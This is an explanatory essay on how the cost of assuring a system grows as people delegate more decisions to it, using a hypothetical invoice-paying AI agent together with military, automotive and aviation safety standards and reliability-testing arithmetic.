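# How the Cost of Assurance Grows as Systems Gain Autonomy

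## What autonomy, assurance and cost mean here

Assurance is all the work that gives people justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. For an autopilot, it includes the engineers' tests before the first flight, the regulator's inspection of their records, and the pilot's monitoring of the instruments in the air. Part of the confidence rests on the pilot, who can notice a mistake and take over. When the owners of a system let it act without a person approving each step, they lose some of this protection and must replace it or accept the resulting losses. How the cost of assurance changes as people delegate more decisions is an old question in aviation and defence. It has recently become a practical one for companies that use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools or accounts over many steps rather than only answering questions.

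People often expect assurance to cost more as systems gain autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, holds that higher levels of autonomy demand "correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". That is plausible, but it doesn't specify whether the next level costs a little more or ten times as much. Stricter controls could also lower the total cost if they replace something more expensive. A more precise answer requires some definitions and a small example.

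### One agent, four levels of authority

Suppose a company has an AI agent that handles supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and works out what the company owes. The company can give it any of four levels of authority:

1. The agent suggests a payment, and a clerk makes it.
2. The agent prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk approves.
3. The agent announces the payment and sends it a day later unless the clerk stops it.
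4. The agent pays alone, and the clerk can read the log afterwards.

The model, the bank account and the invoices are the same at every level, and only the clerk's role changes. A clerk who falls asleep blocks every payment at level 2 but none at level 3.

Autonomy here means the set of decisions a system may make and carry out without a person approving them. The four levels correspond to points on a much older ten-level scale of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. On that scale, according to Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) in *Human control of AI systems*, the computer suggests an action at level 3, acts with approval at level 5, allows time for a veto at level 6, and acts and then reports at level 7. They also note that critics have complained of a lack of empirical validation, and that no proper guidance exists on applying the scale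 to different contexts. The numbers are best read as names for arrangements between a person and a machine.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a newer scale, written for AI agents. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of and where it works. The paper illustrates this by describing how an agent with the same model, tools and research request would behave at each level. The approver's role is narrower than the word suggests, because the agent consults the approver only about consequential actions and obstacles it cannot get round. An agent that needs a clerk to sign every payment would therefore sit near the bottom of the scale, and one that needs a signature only for large payments would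 sit near the top.

Others tie autonomy to ability. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a proposal by Morris and colleagues in which levels of autonomy rise as systems progress towards general intelligence. The two views are compatible, because ability limits which levels would be sensible and the owner still picks one. Some usage data fit this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own products, found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was smooth across new model releases, whereas ability alone should have produced jumps. However, length of work is an imperfect proxy for authority, as Anthropic concedes, and the user base changed over the same period.

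Autonomy is a matter of degree for a system such as an invoice agent, which makes thousands of decisions of several kinds, because a company can delegate some of them and keep others. eVTOL News, an aviation outlet, raises a more basic objection: "autonomous" is a binary word, since a task either has supervision or does not, and levels of autonomy are a muddle. This is nearly right for a single decision, but the invoice agent as a whole can have supervision for some decisions and not for others.

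### Assurance, verification and validation

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from within the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do what its owners intend "without introducing unacceptable risks", within a defined scope and throughout its life. This definition affects cost because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and because assurance has to continue after release. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), uses a narrower definition that excludes assurance for a service in ongoing operation. That is too narrow for a question about delegation, since the company hopes to save the clerk's work of watching the system in operation.

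Within assurance, engineers distinguish verification from validation. NIST, the US standards institute, follows the ISO 9000 family in defining verification as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. It defines validation in nearly the same way, but for the requirements of a specific intended use. In the glossary of SEBoK, the systems engineers' handbook, verification more plainly means having built the system right, and validation means having built the right system.

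Suppose the invoice agent is required to pay only invoices that match an approved order. Testers can verify this by giving it a few thousand invoices, some of them mismatched, and counting the wrong payments. If a thief then gets into a supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice that matches an approved order but has a new bank account number, the agent meets its requirement and pays the thief. This is a failure of validation, which verification would not have exposed, because the requirement itself was wrong for the real use.

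A clerk who has dealt with that supplier for years might have telephoned. People at a checkpoint fill unwritten gaps in the requirements, and before they are removed, somebody has to anticipate those gaps. Regulators have met the same difficulty with robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The participants concluded that the safety argument for an autonomous inspection robot must include mechanisms that account for the absence of human oversight. One of their examples was trespassers on a railway, whom human-operated systems can often manage better.

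### Where the cost falls

The cost of trusting a system with decisions has five parts:

- work before release: analysis, testing, documents and outside review;
- repeated work after each change to the system or its surroundings;
- supervision while it runs;
- delay, when a decision waits for a person;
- residual loss, the expected cost of the failures that remain after all checking.

The last term comes from economics. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an owner's cost of delegating decisions to a manager as the sum of the owner's spending on monitoring, the manager's spending on guarantees of good conduct (called bonding), and a residual loss from decisions that still differ from the ones best for the owner. This residual loss is broader than the engineers' because it includes mediocre choices as well as failures. The analogy is also imperfect because an AI agent has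 no money to post as a bond, so its developer or owner pays for the tests and guarantees. The framework is still useful because an owner who spends less on monitoring may spend more elsewhere, so only the total cost matters.

Invented figures can illustrate this. The company receives 10,000 invoices a year, and at level 2 the clerk spends three minutes on each, or 500 hours in total. After moving to level 4, the company spends 300 extra hours on testing, 100 on retesting after two software updates, and 50 on reading samples of the log. That comes to 450 hours, and suppliers no longer wait for the clerk. With five updates instead of two, at 50 hours each, the total would be 600 hours, which is more than the clerk spent at level 2.

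Residual loss belongs in the same sum. Let *N* be the number of payments, *p* the chance that the agent gets one wrong, *L* the average loss from a wrong payment, and *c* the catch rate, the share of errors that the clerk stops. The expected loss at level 2 is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. At level 4 nobody stops a payment, so *c* is zero and the expected loss is *N* × *p*′ × *L*, where *p*′ is the error rate after the extra testing. The two are equal when *p*′ = *p*(1 − *c*). If the clerk used to catch half the errors, testing that halves the error rate leaves residual loss unchanged. If the clerk was approving everything unread, *c* was already close to zero, and the company was paying for supervision that delayed payments and prevented almost no loss. Feng and colleagues worry about this "rubber stamping" at their approver level, and point out that an agent one easy approval away from an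 action carries much the same risk as an agent that needs no approval.

Costs do seem to shift in this way in practice. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had replaced approval with monitoring. Experience is not the whole explanation, because people who kept using the product may have differed from the start, and manual approval is the default setting. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift in software work from checking by a person towards evidence that the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. That saves reading time, but somebody still has to make sure that the tests test the right thing.

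The cost of repeating assurance work is the easiest to overlook. Kapusta and colleagues make a system's assured status depend on revalidation, either periodically or in response to events. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and a new tool or environment can invalidate them. For a product whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, repeated work could become the largest assurance cost.

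### What else rises with autonomy

Systems with more autonomy are often also more dangerous when they fail, more complex internally, and used in messier environments. Any of these differences can raise the cost of assurance even if people hand no further decisions to the system, so a simple comparison of a robotaxi with a thermostat is almost no evidence of how autonomy affects that cost.

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, scored unmanned vehicles on three axes: independence from humans, complexity of the mission and complexity of the environment. They wrote it for NIST with a working group drawn largely from US defence. Their example was a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle, though nobody thinks of it as highly autonomous. They concluded that independence alone was the wrong measure of a machine's ability. The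 example also shows that a machine with complete authority over its task can be cheap to assure when the task is simple and the worst result is a flooded kitchen.

In one airliner system, autonomy has changed while almost everything else stayed the same. The collision-avoidance system TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For years, pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus (2023) describes a function it added that lets the autopilot fly it, and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, notes that A380 pilots can still choose to fly the same advisory by hand. The advice, the aircraft and the worst outcome are the same either way, though the link to the autopilot is new equipment that had to pass certification. The function was added because of how pilots respond. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from Europe's air-traffic research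 partnership SESAR JU, reports that pilots do not very often respond exactly as the system's designers expect. In trials summarised in SESAR JU's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), the automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds. The change required more work before release, but it reduced delay and probably residual loss.

Severity is how bad the worst credible result of a failure is. If the company raises the invoice agent's payment limit a hundredfold and changes nothing else, only severity changes. Each untested weakness could then lose the company more money, so a careful company would test harder at any of the four levels. Severity and autonomy also varied separately in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, which its model rated from 1 to 10 on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and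 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks of system health averaged 1.1 and 8.0. Some measures combine the two. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores an agent's code on impact and oversight together, which may suit a regulator but makes it impossible to tell afterwards which of them drove the cost.

Software can become more complex without gaining autonomy. For example, the company could replace a fixed matching program with a language model that reads invoices in any format, while the clerk still approves every payment. The regulators in Abeywickrama and colleagues' workshop expected evidence in proportion to the complexity of a robot's function. By that standard, the company would need more evidence even though the software had no more authority. In practice, complexity and autonomy tend to rise together. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67%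 on the most complex.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is a famous and expensive example of how a new environment can invalidate old evidence, even when the code and its authority stay the same. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that the rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence and at a height of some 3,700 metres, after both of its inertial reference systems failed together. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) traced the failure to alignment software carried over from Ariane 4. The software had no use after liftoff, but an old Ariane 4 requirement kept it running, and Ariane 5's different trajectory produced a horizontal velocity value too large for it to handle. No person approved the software's outputs in flight on either rocket, so its authority had not changed.

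### What "grows" could mean

Even with everything else fixed, the claim that cost grows with autonomy can mean at least three things. Each level might add a fixed amount, so that four levels cost 100, 200, 300 and 400. Each level might multiply the cost by a constant ratio, giving 100, 200, 400 and 800. Or cost might grow without limit, so that beyond some point no budget is large enough to reach the required confidence. This happens when the tolerable chance of failure shrinks towards zero and the required testing rises in inverse proportion. Someone who has seen only levels 1 and 2 cannot tell the first two patterns apart, because both start with 100 and 200. The total cost can also fall, as in the TCAS case.

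The shape of the curve also depends on how autonomy is measured. Huang and colleagues warn that the differences between consecutive levels may not be constant. If the step from "pay after approval" to "pay unless stopped" is small and the next step, to "pay alone", is large, a straight line plotted against the level numbers means very little. A firmer scale would use a count or proportion, such as the number of actions between human interventions or the share of payments made without approval.

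An ideal study would take one invoice agent, with the same software, suppliers and payment limit, and randomly assign companies to the four levels. Every company would have to reach the same residual loss, because otherwise the cheapest level might be the one where companies accepted more theft. The study would then add up all five parts of the cost over several software updates, for long enough to see rare failures. Feng and colleagues propose a partial version, which would run an agent on a set of tasks with no user, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen score. This would measure how much supervision the agent needs to reach a fixed level of performance, but not the other parts of the cost.

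Without such a study, the evidence has to come from several partial sources. Safety standards show which tasks regulators require when human control is absent, but not what those tasks cost. Statistical theory gives the minimum amount of failure-free running needed to support a given claim of reliability. Records of certified aviation software include actual spending, though the grades they compare depend much more on how severe a failure would be than on autonomy. Defence programmes and the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner grounded after two fatal crashes, show how much development and failure can cost, but many things changed at once in those cases. Robotaxi fleets come closest to removing the person while keeping the car and the streets the same. Experiments on people who check AI work can use random assignment and directly measure the share of errors caught, mostly for common errors. Budgets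 for AI testing and auditing show current prices, usually without a measure of how much safety the money bought.

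## What safety standards demand as human control is removed

Engineering committees have spent decades deciding how much evidence software needs before it may steer a missile, a car or an airliner. They had no ideal study to draw on either, so their standards record what experienced people think each grade of authority requires. The most informative one here is a US military standard that grades authority and severity separately, so a reader can, at least on paper, hold severity fixed and see how much more evidence is required as authority increases.

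### Authority and severity in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, rates most hazards by severity and probability. Software gets different treatment, because its chance of failure is "difficult at best" to determine and historical data cannot supply it. In place of probability, the standard uses the degree of control that the software has over hardware. It defines five categories of control, with 1 as the highest:

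- Category 5, no safety impact: the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.
- Category 4, influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, and independent backups cover each hazardous condition.
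- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware itself but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. Displays that call for an immediate response from the operator also belong here.
- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and no planned intervention can prevent the accident.

The invoice agent moves through roughly the top four categories as its owner delegates more. It is influential when it suggests payments, close to category 3 when a clerk must approve them, semi-autonomous when the clerk has a day to stop them, and autonomous when it makes payments on its own.

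Severity has four grades. A failure is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could disable someone partially but permanently, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal failure could cost someone a day's work or the owner at least $100,000, and anything milder is negligible. Engineers look up the category and the severity in a matrix, which gives the level of rigour. Here too, 1 is the highest:

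| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Level 5 requires no safety-specific work, and level 4 requires safety-specific testing. Level 3 requires this testing to be in-depth and adds analysis of the requirements and architecture. Level 2 adds analysis of the design, and level 1 adds analysis of the code.

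Moving from semi-autonomous to autonomous software removes the last chance to intervene, but it raises the required level of rigour only for critical failures. If a failure could kill, semi-autonomous software is already at level 1, the most rigorous. If the worst result is a few lost working days, the level is 3 either way, perhaps because analysing the code would cost more than the accidents it prevented. Excluding software with no safety impact, one more step of authority changes the level in six of twelve cases, while one more step of severity changes it in eight.

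The money thresholds apply loosely to the invoice agent, although the Department wrote the standard for military systems. On this reading, the payment limit determines whether more autonomy calls for more rigour. If the agent's worst mistake would cost less than $100,000, the level of rigour is 4 whether the agent suggests payments or makes them alone. If the worst mistake would cost $5 million, the level rises from 4 to 3, 2 and 1 as the owner delegates more.

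### From levels to tasks

JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the armed services' joint software safety authorities, lists the tasks for each level of rigour. Its appendix marks 26 numbered tasks as required at level 4, 37 at level 3, 48 at level 2 and 53 at level 1. Measured by the number of required tasks, the work roughly doubles from the lowest level (4) to the highest (1).

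However, another 49 tasks do not depend on the level, though some of them apply only if the contract calls for them. They include setting up a hazard database, analysing how each function could fail and reviewing every later change. With these included, the total rises by about a third across the levels, from 75 to 102. A project therefore takes on much of the work as soon as its software has any bearing on safety.

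Task counts are a poor guide to effort, because labelling a piece of code with its level counts as one task and so does a detailed walkthrough of all the safety-critical code. The step from level 2 to level 1 adds only five tasks, the fewest of any step, but it could easily add the most hours because all five involve working through the software in detail. For example, testers must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

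The task list is also negotiable. JS-SSA's guide lets the buyer and the developer tailor the tasks by agreement, and says the chosen tasks should make "logical and economic sense". Under the Department of Defense's rules, when a programme leaves out the tasks for level 1, its manager records a high risk and then decides whether to pay for the tasks or seek formal acceptance of that risk. The recorded risk is "serious" for level 2 and lower still for the levels after that. The manager can therefore accept the remaining risk instead of doing the work before release, provided that someone with enough authority signs for it.

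The 2012 edition is still in force, with one amendment. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported to the Pentagon's research and engineering office that the amendment, Change 1, came out in September 2023 and that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. They said a successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if a joint working group recommended it and the department's standards council approved it. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a supplement issued in May.

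The control categories measure whether anything outside the software can stop it, so they are not purely a scale of autonomy. In JS-SSA's glossary, the "control entity" that can intervene may be a person, software or firmware. A developer could therefore move a system from autonomous to semi-autonomous without adding a human operator, by adding an independent automatic check that has time to act.

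The definitions also mix authority with complexity. The autonomous category includes complex software with several subsystems and parallel processors, while the semi-autonomous category describes moderately complex software with few interfaces. Some of the extra rigour in the top row may therefore be due to complexity rather than authority.

### The driver in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using it for military work as well. Engineers rate each hazard rather than the system's level of authority. They rate its severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how well the driver or others involved can avoid harm by reacting in time). Together, the three ratings give a grade from A to D, with D the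 most demanding. Hazards that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

Controllability has three main classes. Under the standard's guidance, a hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer than 90% could. When severity and exposure are both at their maximum, a C1 hazard gets grade B, a C2 hazard grade C, and a C3 hazard grade D.

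Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly towards the edge of its lane on a motorway. The result could be fatal, and cars spend a lot of time on motorways, but nearly every driver would correct the steering, so the function gets grade B. If the same function goes into a car with no driver, and nobody else can prevent the crash, severity and exposure stay the same but controllability falls to C3, and the grade rises to D.

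If the fault instead turns the wheels sharply at full speed, hardly any driver could recover, so the function is at grade D from the start and removing the driver does not raise the grade. This is the same plateau as in the military matrix, but the reason is clearer here. The developer gets no reduction in required assurance for a person who could not have helped.

Controllability is similar to the catch rate *c* in the invoice example, though it applies to the consequences of a fault rather than to errors awaiting approval. If 99 drivers in 100 would have recovered, removing the driver makes each fault about a hundred times as likely to end in harm. In that case, the standard raises the requirement by two grades. The grading table doesn't show whether the extra work makes faults a hundred times rarer, which is an empirical question.

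### Severity comes first in DO-178C

Airliner software follows DO-178C, which uses grades called development assurance levels, or DALs. Holloway and Graydon (2018), working for NASA and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, wrote out the standard's implicit argument in *Explicate ’78*. They explain that the level depends on the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. Engineers determine the level in a separate safety process, and DO-178C then lists the objectives that the software team must meet. Level A is for catastrophic effects, and level E has no objectives.

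This procedure does not rate autonomy. Engineers consider the crew earlier, when they classify how severe a failure would be. Regulators define a failure as more severe if it leaves pilots with too much work to do their job reliably, and less severe if pilots can cope. If a developer removes the pilots, a failure they would have handled may become catastrophic, which moves the software up to level A. The classification depends on correct assumptions about the crew, which is why Boeing's expectations of how pilots would respond to the 737 MAX's MCAS software mattered so much.

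DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. The level D figure is the total of the objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out, though some sources give 24. Moving from level D to C adds 36 objectives, from C to B adds seven, and from B to A adds two. Most of the 36 come from extending the checks to detailed requirements and source code.

Here too, the number of objectives understates the extra time and money that the upper levels require. Level B adds seven objectives and also requires independence for a dozen that level C already includes, which means that someone other than an item's developer must verify it. Level A requires independence for still more objectives.

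The objectives also leave out some of the work that removing a person creates. They are meant to ensure that software meets its requirements, but those requirements come from outside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon point out that a team could follow the guidance faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements. If pilots leave the cockpit and the software was already at level A, the same 71 objectives apply, but writing the requirements takes more work.

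### EASA's levels for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a scale that grades AI systems by their authority. Its March 2024 guidance covered systems up to those that make decisions automatically under human oversight (EASA, 2024). In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next issue, which adds operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August, and the draft is not binding.

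In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) gave the levels as follows:

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user and without a link to any decision.
- Level 1: AI assists a person who is gathering information, analysing it or deciding.
- Level 2: AI takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it.
- Level 3, advanced automation: AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

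*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of the draft, describes a finer division. At level 3A, a remote person can step in after an alert, and at 3B no person takes part. The severity of a failure still determines the DAL, but the depth of most of the other work depends on both severity and AI level.

The draft would raise the cost of assurance in one way and lower it in another. For operations that no human monitors, it proposes an independent oversight system. This saves a salary, but somebody has to build and assure the additional system. An AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Until now, certification has given no such credit for accidents avoided.

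EASA also has a rule for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if people or other means fully and independently verify its outputs. If the organisation relies on the outputs without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Like the invoice company, the organisation can supervise less if it does more work before use. Relying on a tool's outputs can therefore increase the evidence required even when the software is unchanged.

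### Judgement and measurement

All of these documents support requiring more evidence from developers when effective human control disappears and a failure would be serious, but they are much weaker evidence for how much more is needed. In *MIL-STD-882E*, Smith (2012) traced the standard's software section to a 2010 Pentagon handbook and a 2008 NATO guide, with expertise from an existing joint team. Smith's account of the section's origins mentions no accident statistics or experiments. Because the section drew on the NATO guide, agreement between the American and NATO documents should not count as two independent findings.

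According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on the specific reasons for them. Members agreed even less on why an objective belonged at one level and not another. The difference of seven objectives between levels C and B is therefore a negotiated result, not an estimate of how much more evidence level B software needs.

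Negotiated judgement still has some value, because manufacturers help write these standards and then pay to follow them, which gives them a reason to resist useless tasks. But committees also have a reason to keep such tasks, since a committee that drops a task before an accident can expect more blame than one that keeps an unnecessary task for thirty years. It's hard to say which pressure is stronger.

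A recent proposal for AI agents is unusually open about this. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define four levels of autonomy:

- L0: the agent makes recommendations, and a person approves every action.
- L1: the agent proposes a plan, and a person approves it.
- L2: the agent acts within set limits and refers uncertain cases to a person.
- L3: the agent acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards.

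In Tuan and Sanyal's framework, each increase in autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. They call this rule "a framework-level axiom", not a theorem, because engineers choose the number of scenarios and the pass mark. Their pilot generated 1,800 scenarios to compare methods of writing tests. Scenarios built from a formal description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imagined users. This result is useful for anyone testing an agent, but it is not evidence for or against the axiom.

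The axiom is also stricter than MIL-STD-882E, in which half of the steps up in authority for safety-relevant software leave the level of rigour unchanged. The military standard seems closer to the truth, because in the invoice example the pass mark needs to rise when the clerk is removed only to the extent that the clerk was catching mistakes. Separately, the number of scenarios depends on how low an error rate the tests have to demonstrate.

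## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

The most direct evidence that a system rarely fails is a long run without a failure. How long the run must be depends mainly on the failure rate the owner wants to rule out, and can be calculated with simple algebra.

### The failure-free test

Suppose the invoice company will let its agent pay alone once testers have shown that fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes wrong. The testers give the agent invoices one at a time and check each payment. If the agent's error rate is *p*, it handles one invoice correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* invoices in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A poor agent may get through by luck, so the testers choose *n* large enough to make that luck rare. Confidence *C* means that an agent with an error rate of *p* or worse would pass with probability at most 1 − *C*:

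(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest sufficient *n*:

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The agent has to make about 3,000 correct payments in a row.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, whereas ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that can arise even when no part has malfunctioned. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard's worked example uses only 67% confidence and that the standard sets no minimum. At 67%, the required distance is just over a third of that at 95%.

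Passing at 95% confidence means that an agent whose true error rate is at or above the limit had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. An agent exactly at the limit fails the test 19 times out of 20. A developer who wants an even chance of passing needs an agent with a true error rate of about a quarter of the limit, and a 90% chance requires about one twenty-eighth.

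If an error turns up near the end, the testers can't just extend the test, because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, that gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The testers could decide beforehand to allow one error, but they would then need about 4.7/*p* trials. The trials must also be independent (three thousand copies of one invoice would be almost no evidence) and resemble real use, and the testers have to recognise every failure.

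### Miles for a driverless car

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula, with that rate as *p*, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to complete the test.

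A real fleet will have some failures, so *Driving to Safety* also calculates how far the cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
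| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

For deaths, Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles as an answer to the last question, but over that distance a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only an even chance of proving it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the cars were just 5% safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same fleet.

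At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, and a safety driver at an assumed $40 an hour would cost roughly $440 million. The 3.9 million miles for injuries would cost about $6 million at the same speed and wage, so the difference comes entirely from how rare the event is.

The fleet size is the easiest assumption to challenge. On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Jones's arithmetic is right, but running 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation, and it produces the evidence sooner by exposing many more people to the risk.

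### One failure in a billion hours

The argument is older than driverless cars. In 1993, two papers applied it to aircraft, where engineers often require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this rate implies about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems that could fail.

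In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Stopping at the first failure also leaves a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. A test with tolerable error rates would need three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

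Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the test practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 bugs were removed, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern, in milder form, in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

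Littlewood and Strigini also state the problem without confidence levels. An observer who begins with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will survive another *t* hours, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of observation. They note that the committee behind an earlier edition of DO-178C declined to set numerical targets for software errors because no available method could support them. The long lists of objectives in aviation standards therefore partly substitute for measurements that nobody could make.

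Testing takes less calendar time when a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, and each test takes at least as long as the operation it simulates. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days. The invoice agent is closer to this second case, since a computer could replay several years of invoices in days. But someone still has to know the right answer for each invoice, and checking the agent's answers may take longer than running the tests.

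### What removing the supervisor does to the sum

Suppose now that the company can tolerate wrong payments at a rate of *p*, here one in 10,000. The clerk's catch rate, called *c* in the earlier example, is *d* here to avoid confusion with the confidence *C*. If the agent's error rate is *q*, wrong payments reach the bank at a rate of *q*(1 − *d*). That rate stays at or below *p* if the agent's error rate is at most *p*/(1 − *d*), which testers can show with 3(1 − *d*)/*p* invoices. Without the clerk, they need 3/*p* invoices, so removing her multiplies the required testing by 1/(1 − *d*).

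| Clerk's catch rate | Error rate the agent must beat with the clerk present | Invoices to test with the clerk | Invoices to test without her | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 100 |

This is the clearest answer available to the question the standards left open, though it covers only testing, not documents, analysis or the other costs. A clerk who approves everything unread has a multiplier of one. Removing a better supervisor requires more testing, and when the supervisor catches nearly all errors, a small difference in the catch rate changes the multiplier greatly. If the company believes its clerk catches 99% of errors but the true figure could be anywhere from 98% to 99.5%, the multiplier could be anywhere from 50 to 200.

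Car engineers use the same reasoning. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 lets a developer calculate the tolerable rate of a fault by dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the chance that the fault leads to a situation nobody can control, and by similar terms for exposure and severity.

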